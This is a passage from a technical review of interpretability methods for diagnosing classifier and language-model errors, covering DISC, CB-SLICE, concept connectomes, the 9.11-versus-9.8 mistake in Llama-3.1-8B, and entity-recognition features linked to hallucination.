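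and keeps the label of **x**. The weight λ is random and averages one half, so a typical result looks like a double exposure of a dog and a bed, with the label "dog". More sensitive concepts appear more often. If "bed" at 0.127 and "wrinkled" at 0.063 were the only concepts tied to "cat", two thirds of the added images would show beds. DISC recalculates the sensitivities after every pass through the training data, because a network that gives up one shortcut may pick up another.

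### How much the repair improved

Wu and colleagues report that DISC beat the best competing method by 7.5 and 9.6 percentage points on two tasks. The 7.5-point gain was on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs whose training images show each animal in its own typical surroundings. On the group of test images with the lowest accuracy, DISC was 73.5% accurate, compared with 66.0% for the best competitor and 62.1% for ordinary training.

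DISC reached an AUROC of 0.551 on skin lesions, 9.6 points above the best competitor's 0.455. Ordinary training reached only 0.364, which is worse than guessing, because the test images reverse the correlations in the training images and a network that relies on rulers or ink marks ranks the lesions backwards. DISC largely stopped the network from being systematically wrong, but 0.551 is still close to guessing and would be of little use to a doctor.

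DISC did not clearly beat the best competing method on two other datasets. On Waterbirds, which pastes land birds and water birds onto land or water backgrounds, DISC got 88.7% of the hardest group right, while a method that needs group labels got 90.6%. On a dataset of satellite images, DISC reached 36.1% and ordinary training with standard image alterations reached 35.7%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

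Wu and colleagues also blended in randomly chosen concept images to test whether the choice of concepts matters. On MetaShift, random choice gave 64.5% and choosing by sensitivity gave 72.6% in the same comparison, so the sensitivities account for most of the improvement over ordinary training. On skin lesions, random concept images raised the AUROC to 0.493, more than two thirds of the way from ordinary training to DISC. Much of the benefit there came from blending in extra images of almost any kind, so the result is weaker evidence that DISC had found the cause of the errors.

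The names of the concepts are also approximate. For skin lesions, the most sensitive concepts were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained", which Wu and colleagues match to gel bubbles, rulers and ink. When they removed "sofa" and "bed" from the concept bank for MetaShift, the top concepts for "cat" changed from "wrinkled", "bed" and "curtain" to "fireplace", "bedrooms" and "paisley". The repair still worked with these substitutes, and accuracy on the hardest group fell by only 0.2 points, but an engineer who read "fireplace" in the report might wrongly conclude that fireplaces caused the errors.

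### When a valid concept varies too

Whiskers are a good sign of a cat, but they are prominent in indoor close-ups and invisible in photographs taken from across a garden. If "whiskers" scored 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 in the three environments, its variance would be 0.096, not far below the bed's. A valid concept's score may also vary because only some members of the class have the feature, such as a tabby's stripes.

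Each score measures a change in the weights, and training changes the weights little where the network already classifies the images correctly with high confidence. An environment full of difficult images can therefore produce larger scores than an easy one, even if the network relies on the concept equally in both.

This is a practical problem for skin lesions, because the concept bank for that task contained only colours and textures, and varied colour is itself a sign of melanoma. Irregular dots and streaks in a mole are also warning signs, so the concept "dotted" could in principle refer to a gel bubble or to a symptom. If DISC mistook a symptom for a spurious concept, it would blend the symptom into pictures of the other class and teach the network to ignore it.

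The reverse error is also possible. If every cat in the training set lay on a bed, the influence of beds might hardly vary, and the bed would be mistaken for a valid concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in such data could separate the cat from the bed.

DISC has also been proven to make fewer errors than ordinary training once the spurious correlations disappear. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that valid concepts have the same distribution in every environment and that the influence of spurious ones varies by at least a fixed amount. It therefore depends on the rule that whiskers might break. High concept sensitivity is a good reason to inspect a concept, but someone who knows the subject has to decide whether it belongs to the class.

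### From a pile of mistakes to error slices

The engineer could also begin with the mistakes and ask which of them belong together. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, make the idea of an error slice more precise by comparing images within one class:

$$e(S_{y,\,a}) \gg e(S_{y,\,\text{not }a}).$$

Here *e* is the error rate, and the two groups are the images of class *y* with and without attribute *a*. Comparing within the class matters because every attribute of a difficult class would otherwise look suspicious. The definition sets no minimum difference, but the paper's experiments used a minimum of 10 percentage points.

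*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) looks for such slices in concept bottleneck models. These networks first predict a list of named concepts, such as "black bill" or "lake", and then predict the class from that list alone. A wrong class must therefore come either from a wrongly predicted concept or from how the network combines correctly predicted concepts.

The method first looks for error-prone concepts. For each mistake on a validation set, it switches each concept off and on and measures how far the class probabilities move:

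$$T_i = (1-\hat c_i)\,D(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y) + \hat c_i\,D(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y).$$

In this formula, ĉ<sub>*i*</sub> is the predicted probability that the concept is present, ŷ is the list of class probabilities, and the subscript is the value the method sets the concept to. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. For each class, the method averages *T<sub>i</sub>* over the mistakes and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts.

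Suppose the network mistakes a land bird for a water bird with a probability of 0.7, and switching off "medium size" lowers this to 0.2. The divergence is 0.53. If the network gave "medium size" a probability of 0.6, the score is 0.4 × 0.53 = 0.21. The second term is zero because the class prediction uses only a yes or no for each concept, and "medium size" already counts as a yes. At a probability of 0.9, the score drops to 0.05, even though correcting the concept would change the answer just as much. The ranking therefore favours concepts predicted with low confidence and can miss one that the network gets wrong with high confidence.

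Next, the method clusters the mistakes by their scores on these concepts. It converts each probability *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 2.2, and fits a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. At the same time, it trains two simple classifiers that see only how strongly a picture belongs to each cluster. One has to predict which concepts are really in the picture, and the other which concepts the network reported. The quantity to minimise is

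$$L = L_{\text{clusters}} + \lambda\,(L_{\text{true concepts}} + L_{\text{predicted concepts}}),$$

where λ sets the weight of the two classifiers. This encourages clusters in which the pictures share both their true concepts and the network's readings, and so also share a misreading.

Finally, the method describes each slice by the concepts that, if switched, would most change whether a picture belongs to it. For each concept, it lists whether the network predicted it and whether that prediction was correct. To save the engineer time, it first shows the slices whose members are close together and received the same wrong answer.

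### Does it recover known slices?

Konforti and colleagues tested CB-SLICE on four datasets with known weak spots. The weak spots in Waterbirds are land birds on water and water birds on land, and those in their version of MetaShift are cats outdoors and dogs indoors. One weak spot in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits that the network sorts by sex, is blond men. They made the fourth dataset, MNIST-Sum, from pairs of handwritten digits that the network has to add. Ninety percent of the 1-and-1 pairs were red, and 2-and-2 pairs were a tenth as common as other pairs.

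The table includes three of the baselines. Domino clusters images in CLIP's shared space while taking errors into account, GEORGE clusters the network's own activations within each class, and HiBug2 searches for combinations of up to three concepts for which accuracy is low. Each cell describes the discovered slice that best matches a known one. The left-hand figure is the share of its ten most typical images that belong to the known slice, and the right-hand figure is the share of all its images that do. The results are for networks that learned the concepts before the classes.

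| Dataset | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.78 / 0.70 |
| CelebA | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.92 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| MNIST-Sum | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.95 / 0.90 |

Two further baselines, Spotlight and ordinary k-means clustering, never exceeded 0.21 on either measure.

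CB-SLICE clusters only the mistakes, which gives it an advantage that has little to do with concepts. In the Waterbirds validation set, water birds on land make up 44 of 3,696 images, or 1.2%. Based on the error rates that Konforti and colleagues report, these images account for about 23 of 115 mistakes, or 20%. Discarding the correctly classified images therefore makes this slice about seventeen times as common before clustering begins. Konforti and colleagues give this as a likely reason for their lead. On chest X-rays, Liu and colleagues changed another method to cluster only the misclassified images, and in a single preliminary run precision more than doubled for nearly every type of input. A fairer test would give all the methods the same mistakes and similar numbers of slices, since CB-SLICE divided the Waterbirds mistakes into ten slices, while Domino used four and GEORGE six.

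### A misread digit and a rare pair

The descriptions are the more useful part for diagnosis because they separate two causes of error that need different fixes. In one MNIST-Sum slice, the network predicted 5 for pairs of 3 and 3 after classifying the right digit as a 2 and ruling out a 3. The fix is to collect more examples of handwritten threes that resemble twos. In another slice, the network classified both digits of 2 and 2 correctly but still predicted a sum of 5. The concepts are correct in this case, so the fix is to collect more examples of the rare pair.

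In one slice of the Waterbirds dataset, a network misclassified land birds on a lake as water birds. Size and background together explain these errors better than background alone. The network classified about 80% of land birds on water correctly, but in this slice it also misidentified the birds as medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are water birds.

Konforti and colleagues support these explanations with examples. They do not count how many wrong answers become right when someone corrects the named concepts, a test that would be easy to run in a concept bottleneck model.

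A bigger limitation is that most deployed classifiers aren't concept bottleneck models. An engineer would have to train one for the diagnosis, and it may fail differently from the network she wants to repair. On images of dogs indoors, the plain network was right 76% of the time and the two bottleneck models 48% and 42%. On the pairs of 1 and 1 that weren't red, the plain network was right 36% of the time and the bottleneck models were never right. Many of the mistakes that CB-SLICE explains are therefore ones the plain network doesn't make. The method also needs labels for every relevant concept, and it can't identify a cause that isn't on the list of concepts.

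### When people describe a slice

Slices don't always come with a description, so people often have to write one. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do this. They showed 15 participants 40 slices of photographs in which a network had failed to detect an object, and asked them to describe where it fails. For each of the 180 descriptions, they then collected new photographs that matched it and compared the network's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the object in general.

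Participants' descriptions were more often correct for slices from Domino and a similar method, PlaneSpot, than for randomly chosen mistakes. But a description that fitted more of the pictures in a slice was no more likely to be correct, and participants often described the same slice differently.

A slice may look convincing because it contains many failures of one kind. A network may detect most snowy stop signs even if twenty that it missed are all covered in snow, so those misses alone don't show that snow is the cause. CB-SLICE is especially prone to this problem because its clusters contain only errors, so its descriptions need the same test on new images.

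A word that describes a classifier's errors can also be a proxy for their cause. Liu and colleagues deliberately gave a chest X-ray classifier false labels for frontal images, then looked for words that were unusually common in the reports on its mistakes. The word "portable" stood out. It identified the right images, since portable machines take frontal X-rays, but replacing the machines would not have corrected the labels.

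*GH-ESD* (2025) reverses the order by starting with possible failure patterns, which a language model helps propose. A vision-language model then links these patterns to image regions, and a statistical check determines which ones hold. The resulting slices helped improve object detectors, which suggests that at least some of the patterns were real.

### A tricycle with a hood

An error slice describes many pictures, but it doesn't show where in the network an error arose. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) traces concepts from layer to layer to map the ones a network uses for one class, much as a connectome maps the connections in a brain.

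To draw the map, the method runs 50 pictures of the class through the network. It divides each picture into regions with similar activations at the last chosen layer, then subdivides those regions at each earlier chosen layer. It cuts out the regions, feeds them to the network separately and clusters the resulting activations. The centre of each cluster counts as a concept, such as "wheel" or "asphalt", and nobody has to name the concepts in advance.

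Kowal and colleagues link the layers by adapting the TCAV score to measure an earlier concept's effect on a concept in a later layer instead of on a class. They fit a concept vector for "wheel" in the earlier layer and take the regions that belong to "wheel on a road" in the later one. The strength of the link is the share of these regions for which a small step along the wheel vector moves the later activation closer to the centre of "wheel on a road". If that happens for 45 of 50 regions, the strength is 0.9.

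To check that the concepts affect the network's predictions, Kowal and colleagues suppressed one randomly chosen concept per layer for 50 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell faster than when they suppressed random directions. Concepts with stronger links to the class also tended to produce higher class scores.

They then examined a photograph of a tricycle that a ResNet50 had classified as a rickshaw. They drew a map for each class, divided the photograph into regions at four layers, and checked which map contained the concept nearest to each region. The wheel and handlebars matched tricycle concepts. The collapsible hood and the background matched rickshaw concepts from the second layer to the fourth. The photograph also lacked things that the tricycle map contained, such as children.

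This is more specific than a list of active concepts because it suggests where in the network the error arose. The background may also have contributed. Most of the networks studied had only about two concepts per class in the last layer, typically one for the object and one for its surroundings. In image networks like this one, both were strongly linked to the class.

However, the hood's nearness to a rickshaw concept doesn't prove that it caused the error, and Kowal and colleagues say only that it may have. They could have painted out the hood to see whether the answer changed, or checked how often correctly classified tricycles contain regions that look like a rickshaw. A second example doesn't establish the cause either. In a picture of a church that the network called a vault, the door matched a church concept, and the regions around it matched vault concepts from the second layer on.

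The maps are also slow to draw. A map of four layers takes about 15 minutes, and a map of all layers takes about 36 hours. Each diagnosis needs two maps, one for the right class and one for the wrong class.

### When early and late layers disagree

In the tricycle picture, the misreading began early and persisted. A small, preliminary experiment with CLIP suggests that an adversarial attack may produce a different pattern. The experimenters trained a classifier for 36 kinds of fruit and vegetables on CLIP's activations, and separate linear classifiers for simple concepts at each layer. They then attacked a photograph of a lemon until the network classified it as a tomato.

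In the last layer, the reading for "ovaloid", the shape of a lemon, gradually disappeared, and the reading for "sphere" rose. In the first layer and a middle layer, the reading for "sphere" did not change, so the disagreement between layers revealed the attack. A monitor could look for concepts that are absent in early layers and suddenly strong in the last layer, or strong in the middle layers and then absent.

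The experimenters describe the idea as early-stage, and a few pictures aren't enough to estimate how often such a monitor would raise false alarms. The classifiers for "sphere" were also more accurate in later layers, so an ordinary tomato might produce the same pattern. Colours would make a cleaner comparison because they are readable at every layer, but they help only if the attack changes them. When the experimenters turned a lemon into a banana, "yellow" stayed the same throughout. Each layer also has its own concept vector, and two vectors with the same name may not measure the same thing (discussed below).

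Even a reliable monitor of this kind would probably have missed the tricycle error. The hood and background matched rickshaw concepts at both the second and fourth of the four layers, so there was little disagreement between layers to detect.

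## Why did a language model say that 9.11 is larger than 9.8?

In July 2024, TechNode's *large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) reported that several well-known chatbots struggled to say whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot Kimi answered incorrectly until users added "in terms of numerical value". Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released the same month, makes the same mistake with 9.11 and 9.8. Current models don't make this mistake. In Opper's *Is 9.11 bigger than 9.9?*, a poll of four models from 2026 that included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all four answered correctly. The old failure is still instructive because two studies of Llama-3.1-8B attributed the error to different parts of the network, and both reported a repair.

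### A description for every unit

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, released a tool called Monitor in October 2024. Monitor relies on a database from *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) that describes each of the roughly 459,000 units in Llama-3.1-8B. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), a later audit that used the tool, explains how the descriptions were made. The system collects the texts that activate a unit most, and a language model trained for this task proposes several descriptions. A simulator then predicts the unit's activations from each description alone, and the description that gives the best predictions becomes the label. On automated tests, the labels were about as good as a human expert's.

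Monitor can rank Llama's units by activation, which finds those that respond unusually strongly to a question, or by attribution, which is the activation multiplied by the gradient. The two rankings may differ a good deal. For example, a unit for decimal points may be very active without making Llama more likely to choose either number.

A list of several hundred labels is hard to read, so Monitor also has a "linter", named after the programs that flag suspicious lines of code. It looks for groups of concepts that seem out of place. A language model first shortens each label, and a second model turns the short version into a vector. The system merges groups of units as long as the average cosine similarity between them is at least 0.4, and a language model names the result. Because the grouping is based on the wording of the labels, it can put units together that never work together, and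 it places a polysemantic unit according to its single label.

For 9.8 and 9.11, the linter found active concepts for September 11, gravity and Bible verses. None of these is in the question, but the digits suggest all three. 9/11 is a date, a falling object accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared, and 9:8 and 9:11 look like chapter and verse. The activations are ambiguous because they fit several readings of the same input. The Bible reading would also explain the mistake, since verse 11 comes after verse 8.

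### Switching off the Bible

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2024), who described the tool in *Monitor*, tested the suspicion on 1,280 comparisons. Llama got 55% right, hardly better than chance. Switching off 500 randomly chosen units left its accuracy between 54% and 57%, while switching off 500 Bible-verse units raised it to 76%. Switching off a set combining these with other suspected units gave 77% according to the text and 79% according to the figure. The sampling error with this many comparisons is about two percentage points either way, so including the other units helped little or not at all.

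Switching off about one unit in 900 cut errors nearly in half, from 45% of the comparisons to 24%. However, switching off random units is a weak control, because most units do little on any one prompt. A stricter control would be to switch off units that are just as active but have unrelated labels.

The linter also flagged a group of units for climbing. These seemed a likely cause of the error, because American climbers rate a 5.11 route as harder than a 5.9, but removing them didn't help. A plausible explanation based on labels is evidently not enough to identify the units that matter. Someone who relied only on the linter's list would have blamed the climbing units as readily as the Bible units.

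Meng and colleagues leave open why the Bible units matter. Llama may process the numbers as chapter and verse. Alternatively, too many irrelevant concepts may be active at once, and removing a large group of them may reduce the overall interference. The climbing result is some evidence against this second explanation. The units may also be polysemantic and help compare numbers, in which case the label "Bible verses" describes only one of their roles.

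If the verse reading causes the errors, removing the Bible units should help with pairs like 9.8 and 9.11 but make little difference to pairs like 9.12 and 9.11, where the verses and the decimals have the same order. If the units are a general distraction, removing them should help with both kinds of pair. An overall accuracy of 76% is consistent with either account.

There is some evidence that units in this model do share such roles. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identified 28 units in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that do much of the computation for addition. Switching off all the other units in that layer reduced accuracy on sums only from 95% to 86%. The units that the model used for calendar and clock problems were all among these 28, except for one that handled hours. A unit labelled "dates" could therefore also be used in ordinary arithmetic. This finding makes the polysemantic reading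 of the Bible units more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because it concerns addition and cyclic concepts.

### Eleven is greater than eight

Someone can make this mistake without thinking of Bible verses or dates, simply by reading the digits after the decimal point as a whole number. In an example from *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025), another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote step by step that the whole-number parts are equal and 11 is greater than 8, so 9.11 is larger.

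*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the error to the way models split text into tokens. The number 9.11 often becomes "9", "." and "11", and the "11" then looks larger than the "8" in 9.8. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) found that models represent a number digit by digit and not by its value. That finding doesn't predict the error by itself, because comparing the digits in order from the decimal point gives the right answer, since 8 is greater than 1. The network would get the wrong answer only if it aligned the digits from the right, as one would for whole numbers.

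Llama may be especially prone to this kind of mistake. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) asked models to pick the test tube whose concentration was closest to a required dose. If the dose is 785 parts per million, 791 is much closer than 685, but 685 shares more digits with 785. All the models sometimes picked the concentration that shared more digits with the dose, and the Llama-3.1 models did so considerably more often than the others.

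However, digits and tokens can't be the whole explanation, because a model sometimes compares the same numbers correctly. Adding "in terms of numerical value" to the prompt doesn't change the tokens of 9.11. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* looks for the explanation in the text around the numbers.

### One question in three formats

In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B the question about 9.8 and 9.11 in three formats. The model always answered wrongly when "Q:" came before the question and "A:" after it, but always correctly when the question was followed only by "Answer:". For the official chat format, the paper gives the error rate as 95% in one place and 100% in another.

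Sandoval first tested whether format markers take up too much of the network's attention. Each layer of a transformer such as Llama has attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and units, which then process each token separately. In layer 10, format markers accounted for 75.6% of the attention output when the model failed and 59.4% when it succeeded. But shifting this share between 40% and 60% did not change the answer, so the difference was only a symptom of the failure.

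Sandoval corrected the answer by copying the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from one run into another. The output came from a run on the format that gives the right answer and went into a run on the "Q:" format. The same operation in layer 9 or layer 11 failed, and copying whole layers produced gibberish. Copying the layer 10 attention output in the opposite direction, from the failing format into the working one, produced the mistake. If the results hold, the answer depends on something in that output.

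The transplanted activations needn't encode a comparison of the numbers. They might instead make the rest of the network behave as if the prompt had the other format. The prompts are also misaligned, because the opening "Q:" shifts the question two tokens later. The transplant therefore puts an activation from one word at a different word in the other run.

Sandoval also used an SAE to compare the 20 most active features in the two formats. The formats shared 2 of the 20 in layer 7 and 16 in layer 10. Sandoval concludes that the network first separates the formats, then represents both in layer 10 with the same features at different strengths. For example, a feature labelled as a detector of the "Q:" format was 1.53 times as active in the failing format.

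This activation is unstable, since the question means the same in both formats. But a detector of the "Q:" format should activate more strongly when that format appears, so the increase isn't evidence of a malfunction. Nobody ablated the feature to see whether the answer changed, and Sandoval acknowledges that the labels are based only on activation patterns. The 80% overlap isn't specific to layer 10, since layer 31 has it too. The main text puts feature 25523 in layer 10, but an appendix reports the same amplification (15.1 against 9.8) for layer 13. Each layer has its own SAE with its own feature numbering, so one of these layers must be wrong.

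### How many trials are a thousand trials?

The paper reports that the transplant worked in 1,000 out of 1,000 trials. But the model ran at temperature 0, where it always chooses the most probable next token, so the same prompt leads to the same answer each time. The trials therefore repeated a single computation, which shows that it is repeatable but not how well the repair would work on other numbers.

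The evidence on other numbers consists of these five pairs:

| Numbers | "Answer:" format | "Q:" format | Result of the transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Correct | Wrong | Repaired |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Correct | Correct | No error to repair |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Correct | Correct | No error to repair |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Correct | Correct | No error to repair |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Unclear | Wrong | Not repaired |

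Sandoval counts this as success on 80% of the pairs, but the model made the mistake on only two pairs, and the transplant repaired one of them. The paper suggests that 10.9 and 10.11 failed because Llama splits two-digit numbers differently, but Llama's tokenizer keeps numbers of up to three digits whole, so "10" is a single token, like "9". By contrast, the test of the Bible units covered 1,280 comparisons, and about 270 more answers were corrected than spoiled.

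The paper has other inconsistencies that make its results hard to rely on. An appendix lists the "Q:" prompt as the one that always succeeds, but in the main text it always fails. A table gives error rates such as 95% and 85% for models that were run ten times each, although ten runs can only produce multiples of 10%. The analysis of where the right and wrong runs diverge tracks the probability of the token "9" as the start of the correct answer, but the wrong answer also starts with "9".

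### Do even-numbered heads compare numbers?

Layer 10 has 32 attention heads, numbered from 0 to 31. The paper claims that transplanting any eight even-numbered heads repairs the error, that transplanting seven or fewer never does, and that odd-numbered heads never help. It concludes that even-numbered heads specialise in comparing numbers.

The output of an attention layer is a sum,

$$\text{output} = \text{head}_0 + \text{head}_1 + \dots + \text{head}_{31},$$

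and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) states the consequence directly: the order of the heads is irrelevant. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) writes it out for the weights. If heads 4 and 5 trade places along with all their weights, the network computes exactly what it did before. In Llama-3.1-8B, groups of four neighbouring heads share some weights, which limits the possible exchanges, but every group has two even and two odd heads that can trade places freely. Training therefore has no reason to put one skill at the even numbers. A pattern this tidy looks more like a product of the experiment's code than of the network.

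The number of trials doesn't fit the claim either. According to the paper, the experiment ran 50 trials on every subset of the 16 even heads and every subset of the 16 odd heads, which is 131,070 subsets and about 6.5 million runs. But the paper also gives a total of "more than 3,000" trials and a computing time of four to five hours. Finishing 6.5 million runs in that time would require over 360 runs a second. The text also says that a single head never repairs the error, but one chart shows every even head doing so alone.

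Sandoval attributes the threshold of eight heads to five SAE features that must all be active, with each even head contributing to two or three of them. This can't work if one head is enough to activate a feature. If every group of eight of the 16 even heads activates all five features, then at most seven heads don't contribute to any given feature, so at most one group of seven fails to activate it. With five features, at most five of the 11,440 possible groups of seven would fail, but the paper reports that they all do.

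A sudden switch between failure and success is less mysterious than the paper suggests, because a steady change in the scores can produce one. Suppose the wrong answer scores 0.75 higher than the right one and each transplanted head narrows the gap by 0.10. After seven heads the wrong answer still leads by 0.05, and the eighth flips the output by putting the right answer ahead by 0.05. Recording the scores as well as the answers would show whether the network really has a threshold.

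Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, did look at scores. They searched six models for the attention heads that matter most when the model compares four-digit whole numbers. In the four Qwen models, all six heads they identified as carrying the "greater than" signal had odd numbers, such as heads 5 and 7 in layer 24. The candidates in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B had even numbers, and the one in Llama was in layer 15. When the researchers steered the Qwen heads, the preference for "yes" over "no" shifted roughly linearly, with no sign of a threshold. Comparing whole numbers is a different task from comparing decimals, so this study isn't a replication, but its results don't support a general rule about even heads.

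NYU Tandon's notice, *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads*, reports a 60% improvement in accuracy, but the 60% in the paper is the share of the attention pattern that has to be replaced before the answer changes.

### Two repairs for one error

Suppose we accept that each repair works, at least for the question about 9.8 and 9.11. One removes units labelled as Bible verses and the other replaces attention outputs. Both could address a real cause of the error, because an answer can depend on many parts of a network at once.

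Rai, Miller and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *Failure by Interference*. They studied why language models write unbalanced parentheses and found that many heads and units contribute separately to the answer. The model errs when the faulty contributions outweigh the sound ones.

Suppose the sound parts of Llama add 2.0 to the score for 9.8 and the faulty parts add 2.3 to the score for 9.11, so that the wrong answer scores higher by 0.3. Removing units that contribute 0.5 to the score for 9.11 would correct the answer, and so would a transplant that adds 0.5 to the score for 9.8, but neither repair would locate more than a fraction of what went wrong. A successful repair therefore identifies a part that can change the answer, which is useful to an engineer but does not fully explain the error.

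The two repairs might also act at different points on one path. The heads in layer 10 could pass on information about the format, which then makes the Bible units in later layers more active. An easy way to check is to measure the Bible units' activations after the transplant. If they drop, the repairs share a path; otherwise, the units and the heads probably affect the answer separately. Running both repairs on the same 1,280 comparisons would also show whether they correct the same mistakes.

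Sandoval did examine individual units with Monitor's code, but only eight, chosen by how much more active they were in the failing format. Steering these eight never repaired the error. Sandoval takes this as strong evidence that the units behind the mistake are also necessary for correct comparisons and that nobody can separate the two roles. A simpler explanation is that the intervention was too small, since Meng and colleagues had switched off 500 units, and most of Sandoval's eight differed very little in activity between the formats.

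Among ten units that respond to "9.11", the most active one had an activation of 1.80 in the failing format and 1.68 in the supposedly working one. If units like these are nearly as active when the model is right, their activation alone can't predict the error. The mix-up over prompts leaves this uncertain, because if the appendix really used the "Q:" prompt as its working format, it compared two formats that both fail, and we would expect similar activations.

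*LLM arithmetic (2025)*, a blog post, treats dates and Bible verses as the settled explanation. It reports that every model tested could calculate 3.9 − 3.11 when the problem was written in TeX, a notation for mathematical formulas. This result fits the Bible-verse explanation, but it fits the format explanation equally well, because TeX changes the text around the numbers.

### The same mistake in another model

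Others have found Monitor's workflow easy to copy. In a comment on Transluce's founding letter, one user describes asking Llama how many r's are in "berry" and getting the answer zero. Monitor showed groups of units for currencies and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the user suppressed those units, the model correctly answered two. This test covered only one question and had no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than the test on decimals.

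Methods for ranking units by their contribution to an output have also improved. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that Integrated Gradients, a common attribution method, is noisy on deep networks and needs a lot of computation to be accurate. It averages the gradient over several steps between a reference activation and the actual one. Their alternative, RelP, replaces each nonlinear step in the network with a linear approximation fitted to the current input and needs only one backward pass. When Llama-3.1-8B chose between singular and plural verbs, about 200 units selected by RelP almost completely reproduced the model's preference while all the others were held at their average activation. Applying RelP to the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11 would show whether the Bible units are among those that contribute most to the answer.

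Other models seem to represent the right answer internally but still give a wrong one. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) tested models on comparing numbers in different notations, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. The models answered correctly only 50 to 70% of the time, but simple linear classifiers could identify the correct comparison from the models' activations much more reliably.

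*Debugging Numeric Comparisons in LLMs* traced a similar loss in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. The model had to answer questions of the form "Is 9.11 > 9.8?" with only "yes" or "no". On decimals, it was always right when the correct answer was "yes". When the correct answer was "no", it was right 15% of the time if the numbers differed in length and 5% of the time if they had the same length. Just before the last layers, the activations separated the two answers with 80 to 90% accuracy, but the units of the final layer then pushed the output towards "yes". Switching off the 50 most harmful of that layer's 9,216 units improved accuracy, including on comparisons not used to choose those units.

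Reading the decimals as chapter and verse can't explain this pattern. That reading gives the right answer for two decimals of equal length, such as 9.42 and 9.17, yet Gemma did worst on these pairs. Its mistake about 9.11 looks the same as Llama's but comes largely from a bias towards answering "yes". Asking whether 9.8 is greater than 9.11 would have revealed the difference without examining the network's internals, because Gemma's bias then produces the correct answer.

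## Do misfiring concepts explain why language models make things up?

The question about 9.11 and 9.8 contains everything needed to answer it, but a model asked where an obscure basketball player was born needs a fact it may never have learned. Many models name a city anyway. Researchers call this a hallucination, meaning text that reads well but is false or, in a summary, isn't supported by the source document.

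Two explanations for why language models make things up involve concept activations. In false recognition, a feature for familiar names is active even though the model lacks the relevant fact, and this feature prevents the refusal that would otherwise follow. In over-activation, an unclear input activates many concepts that it doesn't contain, and some of them end up in the output.

### A feature for familiar names

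In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues searched for features that separate names a model has facts about from names it doesn't. They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and tested Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B on attributes such as a film's director. A name counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers dropped the rest.

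They then applied SAEs to the activation vectors at the last token of each name and gave every feature a score:

$$s_{\text{known}} = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}},$$

where *f* is the share of names in a group on which the feature is active. A feature that is active on 80% of the known films and 10% of the unknown ones scores 0.70. For unknown names, the subtraction runs the other way. Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the four types, which rules out a feature that recognises only famous films. The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, one of them responded to names like "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

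As a check, the researchers used 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, nearly all of which should register as unknown. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles and the known-entity feature on 6%. The figures were 55% and 22% for Gemma 2 9B, and 76% and 13% for Llama-3.1-8B, on which the researchers repeated the study. As expected, the unknown-entity feature was active more often than the known-entity feature in every model, but in both Gemma models it was inactive on almost half the songs. Some titles may also appear in older text, which would make recognizing them less of a mistake.

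A feature for unfamiliar names might simply respond to improbable tokens. To test this, Ferrando and colleagues compared the features' activations with the probability that the model had assigned to each token. No correlation exceeded 0.067. That sounds decisive, but a feature that is active on only 0.6% of tokens can't correlate strongly with a quantity that varies across all of them. Suppose we treat the feature as simply on or off, and tokens are a whole standard deviation more probable whenever it is on. The correlation would still be only

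$$\sqrt{0.006\times 0.994}\approx 0.08.$$

The known-entity feature of Gemma 2 2B had a correlation of 0.067, so it may partly measure how predictable a name is. This objection is weaker for the unknown-entity feature, whose correlation was zero.

### Turning recognition up and down

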